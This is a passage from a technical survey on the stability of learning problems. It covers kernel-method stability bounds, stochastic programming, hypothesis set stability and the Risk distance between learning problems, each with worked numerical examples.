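DRO users must fix ρ first, and few people can say what a Wasserstein radius of 0.05 means for their application. It is often easier to choose a threshold T at which the risk becomes unacceptable. One can then look instead for the smallest D(Q, P̂) for which the risk of a given predictor under Q reaches T.

For the prediction 0.5 in the running example, the answer in 2-Wasserstein distance is √T − 0.2. At a threshold of T = 0.09, the observations therefore have to move by a root mean square distance of 0.1. In χ²-divergence, the answer is 0.24 at a threshold of 0.06, but no reweighting reaches a threshold above 0.09.

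*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes two measures based on KL divergence. The first, by Suyash Gupta and Dominik Rothenhäusler, uses the smallest divergence D at which reweighting the distribution brings an estimated parameter to zero, where its sign is about to change. The score is e^(−D), so a score near 1 indicates an unstable conclusion. For a normal distribution with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 1, D is 0.02²/2 = 0.0002 and the score is 0.9998. The same weakness appeared in the previous section's audit, where deleting 1% of a million observations with this mean reversed the sign. The second measure, by Hongseok Namkoong and colleagues, puts the condition on the prediction error instead of the parameter.

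For classification errors, reweighting alone again gives no information beyond the error rate. Raising any classifier's error from 10% to 30% requires a KL divergence of 0.15, so all classifiers with a 10% error rate get the same score. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) avoids this by combining reweighting with movement. It applies a penalty θ₁ to moving mass and a penalty θ₂ to reweighting it, and finds the combination with the smallest total penalty that reaches the threshold. An infinite θ₁ allows only the proportions of the observed examples to change, and an infinite θ₂ allows only their values to change. Suppose two classifiers each err on 10% of the examples, but one has most of its correct predictions close to the boundary between classes. If θ₁ is finite, that classifier can reach the threshold with a smaller penalty, so the criterion rates it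 as less stable. In a toy problem with 100 points in each of two classes, setting θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.25 allowed both kinds of change. The calculation also produces the most damaging distribution, so an analyst can see which examples would have to change.

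## Changing the regularisation, the kernel or the set of candidate predictors

The earlier sections mostly changed the data and kept the problem fixed, but the problem is often uncertain too. Analysts usually choose λ and the width of a Gaussian kernel by trying a grid of values. They may also build the candidate set H from the training sample, for example by training a neural network to extract features and then fitting a simple predictor to those features. A slightly different sample could have led to a different λ, kernel or H. (The loss is an exception. Köhler and Christmann (2021), in *Total Stability of SVMs and Localized SVMs*, leave it fixed because an analyst who changes the loss wants a different predictor.)

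### Changing λ alone

For regularised kernel methods with a convex loss, strong convexity limits the effect of λ. Let f minimise the risk plus λ‖f‖², and let g minimise the risk plus μ‖g‖². If we apply the strong convexity inequality from the derivation for neighbouring samples to both objectives and add the results, the risks cancel, which leaves

(λ + μ)‖f − g‖² ≤ (λ − μ)(‖g‖² − ‖f‖²).

The right-hand side is at most |λ − μ| · (‖f‖ + ‖g‖) · ‖f − g‖, so

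‖f − g‖ ≤ (‖f‖ + ‖g‖) · |λ − μ|/(λ + μ).

Christmann and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version, with twice the smaller of λ and μ in place of their sum.

For example, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y f(x))) has slope at most σ = 1. With κ = 1, the norm of the minimiser is at most 1/(2λ). If λ changes from 0.250 to 0.251, both norms are at most 2, and no prediction moves by more than 0.008. If λ changes from 0.25 to 0.5, the next value on a grid that doubles at each step, the bound rises to 1. With 10,000 examples and λ fixed at 0.25, replacing one example moves a prediction by at most 0.0004. The guarantee for the tuned method is therefore far weaker if replacing one example can change the selected λ.

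### Changing the distribution, λ and the kernel together

The total stability theorem of Christmann and colleagues covers all three changes at once. It requires bounded, continuous kernels and a convex loss with slope at most σ. The slope itself must change by at most β times the change in the prediction, which excludes losses with kinks. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two kernels at any pair of inputs, and let λ₀ be the smaller of the two regularisation parameters. If λ₀ exceeds r = κ²β/2, no prediction changes by more than

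(2σ/β) · (total variation distance) + (4σ/(κ²β²)) · |λ₁ − λ₂| + (σ/(2(λ₀ − r))) · Δ.

Bounding each change separately is enough, by the triangle inequality. The first two terms follow from strong convexity, with λ replaced by its lower bound r.

For the kernel term, set the derivative of the objective to zero. This gives

f(x′) = −(1/(2λ)) · E[ℓ′(y, f(x)) k(x, x′)],

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. Changing the kernel by at most Δ changes the right-hand side directly by at most σΔ/(2λ). There is also an indirect effect. If the largest change in any prediction is D, the slopes change by at most βD, which adds at most βκ²D/(2λ), or (r/λ)D. Therefore D ≤ σΔ/(2λ) + (r/λ)D, and solving for D gives the third term. If λ is at most r, the indirect effect may be as large as the change that caused it, and the inequality no longer limits D.

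The logistic loss has β = ¼, so with κ = 1 the floor r is 0.125. The table shows the bounds when λ moves from 0.250 to 0.251, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the kernel changes by 0.01. For a Gaussian kernel e^(−c‖x − x′‖²), raising c by about 2.7% changes the kernel by 0.01.

| Change | Size | Christmann and colleagues | Köhler and Christmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 0.01 | 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 | 0.08 |
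| λ | 0.001 | 64 × 0.001 = 0.064 | 0.016 |
| Kernel | 0.01 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Total | | 0.184 | 0.516 |

The lower bound on λ is a serious restriction. A penalty of λ = 1/√n exceeds 0.125 only with fewer than 64 examples, and λ must tend to zero for the method to learn the best predictor. Christmann and colleagues also prove a theorem for every positive λ, but it requires one kernel's function space to contain the other's, and it measures the kernel change in the norm of the larger space, which is harder to interpret.

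Köhler and Christmann removed the floor, the nesting condition and the need for a differentiable loss, so their theorem covers the hinge and absolute losses. Their bound is

(σ/λ₀) · (2κ² · (total variation distance) + κ²|λ₁ − λ₂|/λ₀ + Δ/2 + κ√Δ).

(Their paper defines total variation to be twice as large, so its first term has no factor of 2.) The term with √Δ appears because the argument about indirect effects fails when slopes can jump. Convexity still bounds a squared distance between the predictors by a multiple of Δ, so the distance itself may be of order √Δ. Making a kernel approximation 100 times more accurate then reduces this term only tenfold.

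They also studied predictors that combine separate fits on different regions of the input space. In one example, the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the average response jumps from −1 to 1 at 0. Moving the border between the two regions from 0 to 0.05 changed the predictor by up to about 0.95, but by only about 0.06 on average. No useful bound on the largest change is possible here, so they bounded the average change.

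Both theorems measure changes in the data by total variation. If a new instrument shifts every input by 0.01, the total variation distance can be 1. At λ = 0.25, the first term alone is then 8, which gives no guarantee because every prediction already lies between −2 and 2.

### The lowest risk and the predictor that attains it

Without a penalty, the best predictor can jump while the best achievable risk stays the same, as in the first section's example with the predictions 0 and 1. If two very different predictors have risks 0.300 and 0.301, shifting each risk by 0.001 can change which one is better. The selected λ can jump in the same way during tuning if two distant values have almost the same validation error.

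Researchers in stochastic programming, which studies decisions made before some uncertain quantity is known, have analysed this difference in detail. *Quantitative Stability in Stochastic Programming* (Rachev and Römisch, 2002) measures the change from P to Q by d, the largest difference between any candidate's risk under P and its risk under Q. This distance compares P and Q only through the losses that occur in the problem, and a Wasserstein or Fortet–Mourier distance often bounds it. The best achievable risk changes by at most d.

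Let h_Q be a best predictor under Q. By the argument at the start of the previous section, its risk under P is within 2d of the lowest, but it could still be far from every best predictor under P. A growth condition limits this distance by requiring the risk under P to rise at a minimum rate away from the best predictors. If every candidate at distance t from the nearest best predictor under P has an excess risk of at least ctᵏ, then h_Q lies within (2d/c)^(1/k) of a best predictor under P. This bound is proportional to d when k = 1 and to √d when k = 2. Rachev and Römisch's theorem also allows constraints that depend on the distribution, which adds a term to the bound.

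One example is a newspaper seller who orders copies before knowing the demand. If a copy costs 1 and sells for 2, the cost of ordering x copies when demand is y is |x − y| − y, so the best order is the median demand. Because demand is a whole number, the expected cost is piecewise linear in x, and the growth condition holds with k = 1. For small changes to the demand distribution, the best order therefore moves at most in proportion to the Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new distributions.

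For a smooth distribution, the median can move much more. If values are uniform on [0,1], predicting a has risk ¼ + (a − ½)² under absolute loss, so k = 2 and c = 1. If every value between 0.499 and 0.54 is then moved up to 0.54, the distribution changes by only 0.00084 in Wasserstein-1 distance, but the median rises from 0.5 to 0.54. The bound on this change is √(2 × 0.00084) = 0.041, very close to the actual 0.04, so the square root is necessary in general.

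A better rate is possible if the difference between the two risks, R_P − R_Q, changes by at most s times the distance between candidates. Quadratic growth then puts h_Q within s/c of the best predictors under P. For the mean under squared loss, s is twice the difference between the means of P and Q and c is 1, so the bound is only twice the true change. A penalty λ‖f‖² also gives quadratic growth, with c = λ, for any distribution. The bounds for regularised kernel methods are therefore proportional to the change in the distribution, with no square root. Guo and colleagues brought this kind of analysis to kernel methods. They note that it was well known in stochastic programming but, as far as they knew, new to machine learning.

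### Sets of near-optimal predictors

When no growth condition holds, even the set of all best predictors can be unstable. Suppose y is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the loss is the absolute error. Every prediction in [0,1] has a risk of ½. If the probability of a 1 rises to 0.501, the only best prediction is 1. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets of best predictions is 1, although no prediction's risk has changed by more than 0.001.

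The set of all predictions with a risk within 0.002 of the minimum is the whole interval [0,1] in both cases. Römisch and Wets (2007), in *Stability of ε-Approximate Solutions to Convex Stochastic Programs*, proved that near-optimal sets are stable whenever the risk is convex. Let t be the tolerance and D the diameter of a ball that contains both near-optimal sets. For small enough t and any d below t, the Hausdorff distance between the sets is at most

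2Dd/t.

The proof shows that each predictor in one near-optimal set is close to some predictor in the other. If h has a risk under P within t of the lowest, its risk under Q is within t + 2d of the lowest. By convexity, moving h a fraction 2d/(t + 2d) of the way towards a best predictor under Q reduces its excess risk under Q to t or less. This changes h by at most 2dD/(t + 2d). With D = 1 and d = 0.001, every near-optimal predictor for one distribution is within 0.2 of a near-optimal predictor for the other when t = 0.01, and within 0.02 when t = 0.1.

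This guarantee is useful because numerical methods usually return near-optimal rather than exactly optimal solutions. But an algorithm may return any member of the near-optimal set, so the solution it returns can move from one end of the set to the other even when the set hardly changes.

The result also fails without convexity. Suppose H contains only two predictors, with risks 0.300 and 0.301, and the tolerance is 0.001. Both are near-optimal, but any increase in the difference between their risks removes the second from the near-optimal set.

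### Candidate sets that depend on the sample

Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, study algorithms that work in two stages. The first stage uses the sample S to build a candidate set H_S, and the second chooses a predictor from it. They call the first stage stable at level γ_H if, for all neighbouring samples S and S′, every h in H_S has a partner h′ in H_S′ with

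|ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h′, z)| ≤ γ_H at every test point z.

This bounds the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, where the distance between two predictors is the largest difference in their losses.

Suppose an analyst computes the mean of 101 observations in [0,1] and then chooses any number within 0.1 of it. Replacing one observation shifts the interval of allowed numbers by at most 1/101, so under absolute loss γ_H is at most 1/101. The chosen number may still change by slightly more than 0.2, because the definition of γ_H puts no condition on the second stage, where the analyst chooses a number from the interval.

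For losses between 0 and 1, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H_S satisfies

R(h) ≤ empirical risk of h + 2C + (1 + 2nγ_H)√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here C is a form of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of predictors can fit random noise. For a fixed set, one gives each example a random sign, finds the predictor whose losses correlate best with the signs, and averages that correlation over random choices of the signs. When the set depends on the sample, swapping a training example with a fresh one also changes the set. For C, the signs therefore also determine which examples to swap before building the set.

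The last term comes from applying the bounded differences inequality to the largest gap in the set, which changes by at most 2γ_H + 1/n when one example is replaced. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this term is 0.046 if γ_H = 1/n but 3.05 if γ_H = 0.01. For a fixed set, γ_H is zero and the bound reduces to the standard one based on Rademacher complexity.

If the members of H_S are all similar, we can avoid C. Let w be the largest difference in loss between any two members of the same set. The whole algorithm then has uniform stability of at most γ_H + w, whichever member the second stage picks, so the high-probability bounds for uniformly stable algorithms apply, including the 2026 bound without log n.

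The bound with C is useful when the first stage is stable and the second is not:

- **Learned features.** If replacing one example moves the features of any input by at most 1/n, and the second stage uses functions and a loss that are both 1-Lipschitz, then γ_H is at most 1/n. The second stage can be plain ERM.
- **Distillation.** The first stage trains a complex predictor, and the second picks a simpler one close to it. If the complex predictor changes from f to f′, the partner of h is h + f′ − f, which is exactly as far from f′ as h was from f. This requires the simpler class to contain the shifted predictor.
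- **Weighted bagging.** The second stage may choose the weights of the bagged predictors by looking at the data, as long as no weight is too large. If the bags grow more slowly than √n and there are enough of them, the gap tends to zero even when the base algorithm is unstable.

### Whole training runs

The parameter vectors that a training run visits also form a set that depends on the sample. A bound for the whole set applies wherever the analyst stops the run. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) explain in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that bounds over the entire parameter space are useless for deep networks, whereas a run visits only a small part of that space. Earlier bounds for runs contained a term for the information that the run carries about the sample. Nobody can compute this term for practical training methods, and it may be infinite.

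*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the information term with a form of set stability. The definition of Foster and colleagues does not account for the random choices of SGD, and computing their complexity C would require a number of training runs that grows exponentially with n. Tuci and colleagues instead consider any rule that picks one parameter vector from the run on S, such as the one with the largest gap. The run on S′ must contain a parameter vector whose loss at each test point differs from that of the picked vector by at most γ_T, on average over the random choices. If the samples differ in J examples, the limit is Jγ_T.

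If J divides n, the expected value of the largest gap along the run is at most

2C_J + 2Jγ_T,

where C_J is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the visited parameter vectors, measured on J fresh examples. The idea of the proof is to split the sample into blocks of J examples and replace one block with fresh data. This costs at most 2Jγ_T and makes the run independent of the original block, so the usual argument for a fixed set applies to that block. Larger blocks reduce C_J but increase the cost of replacing them, and the best compromise is of order γ_T^(1/3).

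For example, suppose a run visits 1,000 parameter vectors, with n = 10,000, γ_T = 1/n and losses between 0 and 1. With J = 625, the standard estimate of C_J for a finite set gives a bound of 0.30 + 0.125, or about 0.42. For 1,000 predictors fixed in advance, the expected largest gap is at most 0.02. Tuci and colleagues can improve on the estimate of C_J by using the geometry of the run. One of their measures takes the shortest tree joining all the visited points and adds up its branch lengths, each raised to some power. This sum is small when the run stays in a small region.

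To bound γ_T, they add up the stability bounds for the individual steps. For T steps on smooth convex losses, this gives a bound of order T²/n, which is very pessimistic. With L = 1, a step size of 0.01 and ten passes over 10,000 examples, the sum is 10,000. With the same settings, the earlier comparison of two SGD runs gave a bound of 0.2 on the distance between their final parameters. That bound only grows during the run, so 0.2 also bounds γ_T. Even 0.2 is too large for the theorem, which multiplies it by 2J.

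Tuci and colleagues estimated γ_T numerically and found that it fell as n grew. But γ_T, like γ, is the same for real and random labels, so if the bound is to explain why networks generalise only on real labels, the difference has to come from the complexity term.

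## A distance between whole learning problems

The total stability theorems in the previous section let the data, λ and the kernel change together, but they cover only one family of methods and require the inputs, the responses and the loss to stay the same. A hospital that wants to predict how many days its patients will stay may have to use another hospital's records, which contain different measurements and give the stay in weeks. Mémoli and colleagues introduced the Risk distance to compare problems like these, in which every part may differ.

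A problem, in their sense, is a list of five components,

G = (X, Y, P, ℓ, H),

where X is the set of possible inputs, Y is the set of possible responses, P is the joint distribution of input and response, ℓ is the loss and H is the set of candidate predictors. Every candidate must have a finite risk. Predictions must themselves be elements of Y, so a classifier that outputs probabilities instead of labels needs a slightly more general definition.

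### Building the distance

Let G′ = (X′, Y′, P′, ℓ′, H′) be a second problem. If the examples of G are X-rays and those of G′ are blood tests, there is no obvious distance between an example of one and an example of the other. But losses are numbers in both problems, so we can compare those. The definition has four steps:

1. Choose a coupling π of P and P′, which pairs a random example z of G with a random example z′ of G′.
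2. Choose a correspondence C between H and H′, so that every predictor in either set has at least one partner in the other.
3. For each pair (h, h′) in C, average |ℓ(h, z) − ℓ′(h′, z′)| over π. The largest of these averages is the distortion of the alignment.
4. Take the smallest distortion over all couplings and correspondences.

In one line,

d_R(G, G′) = smallest, over π and C, of the largest, over pairs (h, h′) in C, of E_π |ℓ(h, z) − ℓ′(h′, z′)|.

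For example, suppose there is no input, the response is 0 or 1, the candidate predictions are 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The response is 1 with probability 0.3 in G and 0.4 in G′. We can pair each prediction in G with the same prediction in G′ and couple the responses so that they differ with probability 0.1. The losses then differ with probability 0.1 for both predictions, so the Risk distance is at most 0.1. The best achievable risks are 0.3 and 0.4, and a result below shows that the distance is at least the difference between them, so it is exactly 0.1.

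Now suppose the response in G′ is 1 with probability 0.7. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.4, but the Risk distance is 0 because G′ is G with the labels swapped. If we pair the prediction 0 with the prediction 1 and couple each response y with 1 − y, all the losses agree.

The coupling is the Wasserstein part of the definition and the correspondence is the Hausdorff part. If each problem has only one predictor, there is only one correspondence, and the Risk distance is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions of the two predictors' losses. If each problem has only one possible example, there is only one coupling, and the Risk distance is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of losses on that example. In general, the same coupling must be used for every pair of predictors in the correspondence.

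### The Gromov–Wasserstein distance

The closest relative of the Risk distance compares shapes that do not lie in the same space. A shape here is a set of points with a distance between any two of them and a distribution of mass over them. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which Mémoli introduced in 2007, takes a coupling of the two mass distributions and draws two independent pairs (x, x′) and (w, w′) from it. It then compares the distance between x and w in the first shape with the distance between x′ and w′ in the second:

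½ · smallest, over couplings, of E |d(x, w) − d′(x′, w′)|.

Suppose one shape consists of two points 1 apart, the other of two points 3 apart, and each point has half the mass of its shape. If we match the points one to one, two independent draws land on different points half the time, and the distances then differ by 2. The average difference is therefore 1, and the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is half of that, 0.5. The calculation doesn't depend on where one shape lies relative to the other.

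The Risk distance uses a loss where this formula uses a distance. A shape becomes a learning problem if the response is a random point of the shape, the candidates are all constant predictions, and the loss is the distance from the prediction to the response. Mémoli and colleagues prove that, for compact shapes, two such problems have Risk distance 0 exactly when the shapes have Gromov–Wasserstein distance 0. Otherwise, the two distances can differ, because the Risk distance takes the worst pair of predictions instead of an average.

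### Bounds for each kind of change

The main guarantee is that the best achievable risk B moves by at most the Risk distance:

|B(G) − B(G′)| ≤ d_R(G, G′).

If an alignment has distortion t, the risks of two paired predictors differ by at most t, because a difference between averages is at most the average difference. Since every predictor in either problem has a partner, the two problems' lowest risks also differ by at most t.

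To use this guarantee, we need an upper bound on the Risk distance, and any single alignment gives one. Pairing each predictor with itself is enough when the loss or the distribution changes, and pairing each example with itself is enough when the set of candidates changes. In the table, M is an upper bound on the loss.

| Change | Upper bound on the Risk distance |
|---|---|
| The loss ℓ becomes ℓ′ | Largest value, over h in H, of E\|ℓ(h, z) − ℓ′(h, z)\| |
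| The distribution P becomes P′ | M × total variation distance |
| Sampling bias multiplies the density at z by f(z) | (M/2) × E\|1 − f(z)\| |
| A region of mass s is missing from the data | M × s |
| Noise redraws a share ε of binary labels at random, with loss 1 for an error | ε/2 |
| The set H becomes H′ | Hausdorff distance, with E\|ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h′, z)\| as the distance between predictors |

The first row covers replacing a loss with a more convenient one. For example, the absolute loss |r| of a residual r has a kink at 0. Replacing it with r²/0.04 + 0.01 when |r| is below 0.02 removes the kink and changes the loss by at most 0.01, so the Risk distance is at most 0.01.

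The Risk distance also depends on the scale of the loss. Measuring a cost in cents instead of dollars multiplies all distances by 100. Adding a constant to every loss moves the problem by that constant, although the ranking of the predictors stays the same. Mémoli and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a loss with meaningful units, or subtracting the best achievable risk first.

The bound for label noise is ε/2 rather than ε because a redrawn label equals the old one half the time. More generally, if the loss changes by at most L times the change in the response, the bound is L times the average error in the recorded responses.

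The published corollary on sampling bias omits the factor M, which is necessary and appears in the proposition behind the corollary. Suppose an error has a loss of 10, and the only predictor in H is wrong exactly on a region with 2% of the mass. Removing that region lowers the best achievable risk from 0.2 to 0, so the Risk distance is at least 0.2. The corollary as printed would give an upper bound of 0.02. It is correct only for losses of at most 1.

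In the last row, two predictors are close if their losses are close on average. This requirement is weaker than the set stability of Foster and colleagues, which compares losses at every test point. Under this requirement, neural networks with one hidden layer and a continuous non-polynomial activation are at Risk distance 0 from the set of all continuous functions if the inputs lie in a compact set and the loss is uniformly continuous. This holds only if the hidden layer can be as wide as needed.

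### Whole distributions of losses

The loss profile of a predictor is the distribution of its loss on a random example. Suppose one predictor always has a loss of 0.1, while another has a loss of 1 on 10% of the examples and 0 on the rest. Both have a risk of 0.1, but the Wasserstein-1 distance between their profiles is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If each is the only candidate in its problem, the Risk distance between the two problems is 0.18, even though their best achievable risks are the same.

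For larger problems, Mémoli and colleagues collect the profiles of all the candidates into a set and compare two such sets by their Hausdorff distance, using W₁ as the distance between profiles. They prove that

|B(G) − B(G′)| ≤ Hausdorff distance between the profile sets ≤ d_R(G, G′).

A small Risk distance therefore limits more than the change in average loss. For example, the average of the worst 5% of a predictor's losses changes by at most 20 times the W₁ distance between profiles, so the lowest such average among the candidates changes by at most 20 times the Risk distance.

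The second inequality can be strict because profiles do not record which examples a predictor gets wrong. Suppose G has two candidates that are wrong on the same half of the examples, and G′ has two candidates that are wrong on opposite halves. All four profiles are the same. But if a coupling makes the errors in G disagree with those of one candidate in G′ on a share s of the examples, they disagree with those of the other candidate on 1 − s. The larger of these shares is smallest when s = ½, so the Risk distance is ½.

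### Why the definition takes this form

A pseudometric is a distance that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality but may be zero between different objects. The Risk distance is the largest pseudometric that meets two conditions:

1. If G′ simulates G, the distance between them is 0.
2. If G and G′ differ only in their losses, the distance is at most the largest average change in loss for any candidate.

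G′ simulates G if we can map the inputs and responses of G′ to those of G so that P′ becomes P, and every candidate in either problem has a counterpart in the other with the same losses. For example, replacing the separate intercept in a linear regression with a constant input of 1 gives a new problem that simulates the old one. Splitting one label into two that the loss treats as equal also gives a simulation. We need the largest distance that meets both conditions because a distance of zero between all problems would also meet them.

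To prove the theorem, let d be any pseudometric that meets the conditions. Any alignment of G and G′ defines two new problems whose examples are the coupled pairs (z, z′) and whose candidates are the paired predictors (h, h′). The loss is ℓ(h, z) in the first problem and ℓ′(h′, z′) in the second. The first problem simulates G and the second simulates G′, so by condition 1 and the triangle inequality, d(G, G′) equals the distance between the new problems under d. The new problems differ only in their losses, so by condition 2 this distance is at most the distortion of the alignment. This holds for every alignment, so d(G, G′) is at most the Risk distance.

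The theorem also makes other guarantees easier to prove. For example, the Hausdorff distance between profile sets is a pseudometric that meets both conditions, so it cannot exceed the Risk distance.

### Adding up several changes

Because the Risk distance satisfies the triangle inequality, we can bound the combined effect of several changes by adding their separate bounds. Suppose the task is binary classification and the loss is 1 for an error.

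| Change | Bound |
|---|---|
| Noise redraws 10% of the labels at random | 0.05 |
| A region of mass 0.02 is missing from the data | 0.02 |
| A simpler set of candidates, at Hausdorff distance 0.01, replaces H | 0.01 |
| All three together | 0.08 |

The best achievable risk therefore changes by at most 0.08. If the lowest error rate is 0.10 in the intended problem, it is between 0.02 and 0.18 in the available problem.

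Each bound must use the distribution produced by the previous change. The 0.02 is the mass of the region after the noise, and the 0.01 is an average over the data that remain. Using the original distribution would make little difference here, but if half the data were missing, two predictors that disagree on 1% of the original examples could disagree on 2% of the remaining ones.

The true change may be much smaller than the bound, because some changes partly offset others. Suppose H contains a single predictor, which has an error rate of 0.10 and is always wrong in the region that goes missing. The noise raises its error rate to 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. Its error rate inside the region is now 0.95, so dropping the region lowers the overall rate to (0.14 − 0.02 × 0.95)/0.98 = 0.123. A simpler predictor at distance 0.01 has an error rate of at most 0.133, so the total increase from 0.10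 is at most 0.033.

An analyst who knows the noise rate can also correct for it. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) describes a corrected loss whose average on corrupted data equals the average of the original loss on clean data. With 10% of binary labels redrawn, the corrected loss is 1.056 for an error and −0.056 for a correct prediction. Learning is slower with the corrected loss. For ERM over a finite set of candidates, the bound on the error is proportional to the largest absolute value of the loss, so the noisy sample has to be about 11% larger for the same guarantee.

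### Similar problems with different solutions

The definition of the Risk distance does not involve a learning algorithm, so the distance does not limit how much a trained predictor changes, even when the distance is 0. For example, suppose the response is always 0 in G and always 1 in G′, and the only candidate predictors are the constants 0 and 1. Exchanging the labels shows that the Risk distance is 0, but the best predictor for G is always wrong in G′.

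Transferring a predictor requires knowing the alignment as well as the distance. If an alignment has distortion t and the risk of h is within s of the lowest in G, then the risk of its partner h′ is within s + 2t of the lowest in G′. The three changes in the table pair each predictor with itself or, in the last step, with a close neighbour. A best predictor for the available problem therefore has a partner in the intended problem whose risk is within 0.16 of the lowest. This partner may be very different from the best predictor for the intended problem, since two very different predictors can have nearly the same risk.

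Finding the best alignment is hard. Mémoli and colleagues prove that deciding whether the Risk distance is 0, even for finite sets of inputs and responses, is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are identical except for the names of their vertices. The proof turns each graph into a shape, with the number of steps between two vertices as their distance, and then turns the shape into a learning problem as described above. They expect computing the exact distance to be NP-hard in general and regard the distance as a tool for proving guarantees. An explicit alignment still gives an upper bound on the distance, and the difference in best achievable risk or in loss profiles gives a lower bound.

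Another limitation concerns small samples. For m examples, the Rademacher complexity of a problem, which measures how well its candidates can fit random noise, is

E [largest value, over h in H, of (1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ ℓ(h, zᵢ)],

where the examples zᵢ are random draws from P and the signs sᵢ are independent fair draws from 1 and −1.

Two problems can be very close in Risk distance but have quite different complexities. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs, the label is always 0, and each of N candidates predicts 1 at a single, different input and 0 elsewhere. Every candidate has a risk of 1/N, so the Risk distance to a trivial problem with one predictor and no loss is 1/N. With m = 1, the trivial problem has complexity 0, while the other problem has complexity ½ for every N above 1. This is because one candidate is wrong on the example and another is right, so the largest signed loss is 1 when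 the random sign is positive and 0 when it is negative, which averages to ½.

The discrepancy shrinks as m grows. With a million inputs and m = 10, the complexity is about 0.1. In general, the complexities of two problems differ by at most the Risk distance plus twice the complexity of the set of functions |ℓ(h, z) − ℓ′(h′, z′)|. The complexity of this set typically falls like 1/√m.

### Weighting the candidates

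The Risk distance depends on the worst pair of predictors, even if nobody would choose them. Suppose there is no input, the response is always 0, the loss is squared, and any real number is allowed as a prediction. If half the recorded responses then change from 0 to 0.01, the Risk distance between the old and new problems is infinite. For a prediction b, moving the response from 0 to 0.01 changes the loss by about 0.02|b|, which grows without limit as |b| grows. Pairing the predictions of the two problems differently does not avoid this.

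Mémoli and colleagues therefore define a weighted version, in which each problem includes a probability distribution over its candidates. These weights can express a prior belief about which candidates are reasonable. A coupling of the two sets of weights replaces the correspondence, and an average over pairs of predictors replaces the maximum. Like the Wasserstein distance, the weighted distance has a version for each power p. In the example, if the weights follow a standard normal distribution and p = 1, the distance is at most 0.008.

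However, a small weighted distance no longer guarantees a similar best achievable risk. Suppose one of 1,000 equally weighted candidate predictors has no loss and the others always have a loss of 1. Replacing the good candidate with another bad one gives a problem at a weighted distance of only 0.001 from the original for p = 1, but raises the best achievable risk from 0 to 1. A small weighted distance instead guarantees that the loss profile of a predictor drawn at random according to the weights has nearly the same distribution in both problems.

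### Valleys in the risk

Gradient descent moves through the set of candidates in small steps, so its success depends on where the risk has valleys and how high the barriers between them are. The Risk distance between two problems can be small even when their valleys and barriers differ greatly.

Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0,1] and the label is always 0. Each candidate predicts 1 on an interval that starts at 0 or ends at 1, and predicts 0 elsewhere, so its risk is the length of the interval. Any such interval can shrink gradually to nothing, so the only local minimum is the empty interval, with risk 0. Removing the non-empty intervals that start at 0 and are shorter than 0.01 moves the problem by at most 0.01, but it makes the interval from 0 to 0.01 a second local minimum. To reach the empty interval from there in small steps, the interval would have to grow until it covers all of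 [0,1], where the risk is 1, and then shrink as its left endpoint moves to 1.

The connected Risk distance allows only correspondences in which, for any connected set of predictors in one problem, the pairs that include its members also form a connected set. Mémoli and colleagues relate this distance to the Reeb graph of the risk, which contracts each connected set of predictors with equal risk to a single point. When the graph is drawn with risk as height, each valley appears as a downward branch.

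They prove that the Reeb graph moves by at most the connected distance. If the connected distance between two problems is t, any valley deeper than 2t in one has a counterpart in the other, and the lowest risks in the two valleys differ by at most t. For instance, if label noise contributes 0.05 and an approximate loss contributes 0.01, t is at most 0.06, and any new valley is at most 0.12 deep. In the interval example, the new valley is 0.99 deep, so the connected distance is at least 0.495.

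The bounds for a changed loss, biased sampling and label noise also hold for the connected distance, because they pair each predictor with itself. The bound for a changed set of candidates does not hold for that distance, as the interval example shows.

### The problem that a sample defines

Replacing P with the empirical distribution of the training sample gives the empirical problem, whose best achievable risk is the lowest empirical risk. Mémoli and colleagues prove that the Risk distance between the empirical problem and the true one tends to 0 with probability 1 under four conditions:

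- The set of responses is compact, which means roughly that finitely many of them can approximate all the others to any accuracy.
- The loss is continuous.
- The set of candidates is compact, with the average difference in loss as the distance between predictors.
- The average of |ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h′, z)| over the sample converges to its average under P, uniformly over all pairs of candidates.

The total variation bound does not help directly, because the total variation distance between a sample and a smooth distribution is always 1. The proof therefore approximates both problems by finite ones, keeping finitely many candidates, sorting the responses into finitely many bins and grouping inputs that receive the same predictions. The total variation distance then tends to 0 by the law of large numbers.

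Sorting the responses into bins turns a regression problem into a classification problem. Suppose the responses lie in [0,1], the loss is the absolute error, and there are 100 bins of equal width. The new loss between two bins is the largest loss between a point in one and a point in the other. This loss exceeds the original by at most two bin widths, so the Risk distance is at most 0.02.

The uniform convergence condition is necessary. In the earlier example of a rule that memorises its training inputs, the lowest empirical risk is 0 and every true risk is 1, so the Risk distance is at least 1 for every sample size.

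The theorem does not establish how fast the distance shrinks, and Mémoli and colleagues leave this as an open question. When there are only N possible examples, the total variation bound implies that the average Risk distance is at most (M/2)√(N/n), which is 0.05 for N = 100, n = 10,000 and M = 1.

### Le Cam's distance between experiments

Statisticians have long had a distance between whole statistical models. Lucien Le Cam developed its theory over almost half a century, as *Some thoughts on Le Cam's statistical decision theory* (2011) recounts. A statistical experiment is a family of distributions P_θ for the data, one for each possible state θ of the world. Le Cam's deficiency measures how well data from one experiment E can imitate data from another experiment F with distributions Q_θ:

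δ(E, F) = smallest, over random transformations K, of the largest, over θ, of the total variation distance between K(P_θ) and Q_θ.

The transformation K must not depend on θ, because the statistician does not know θ.

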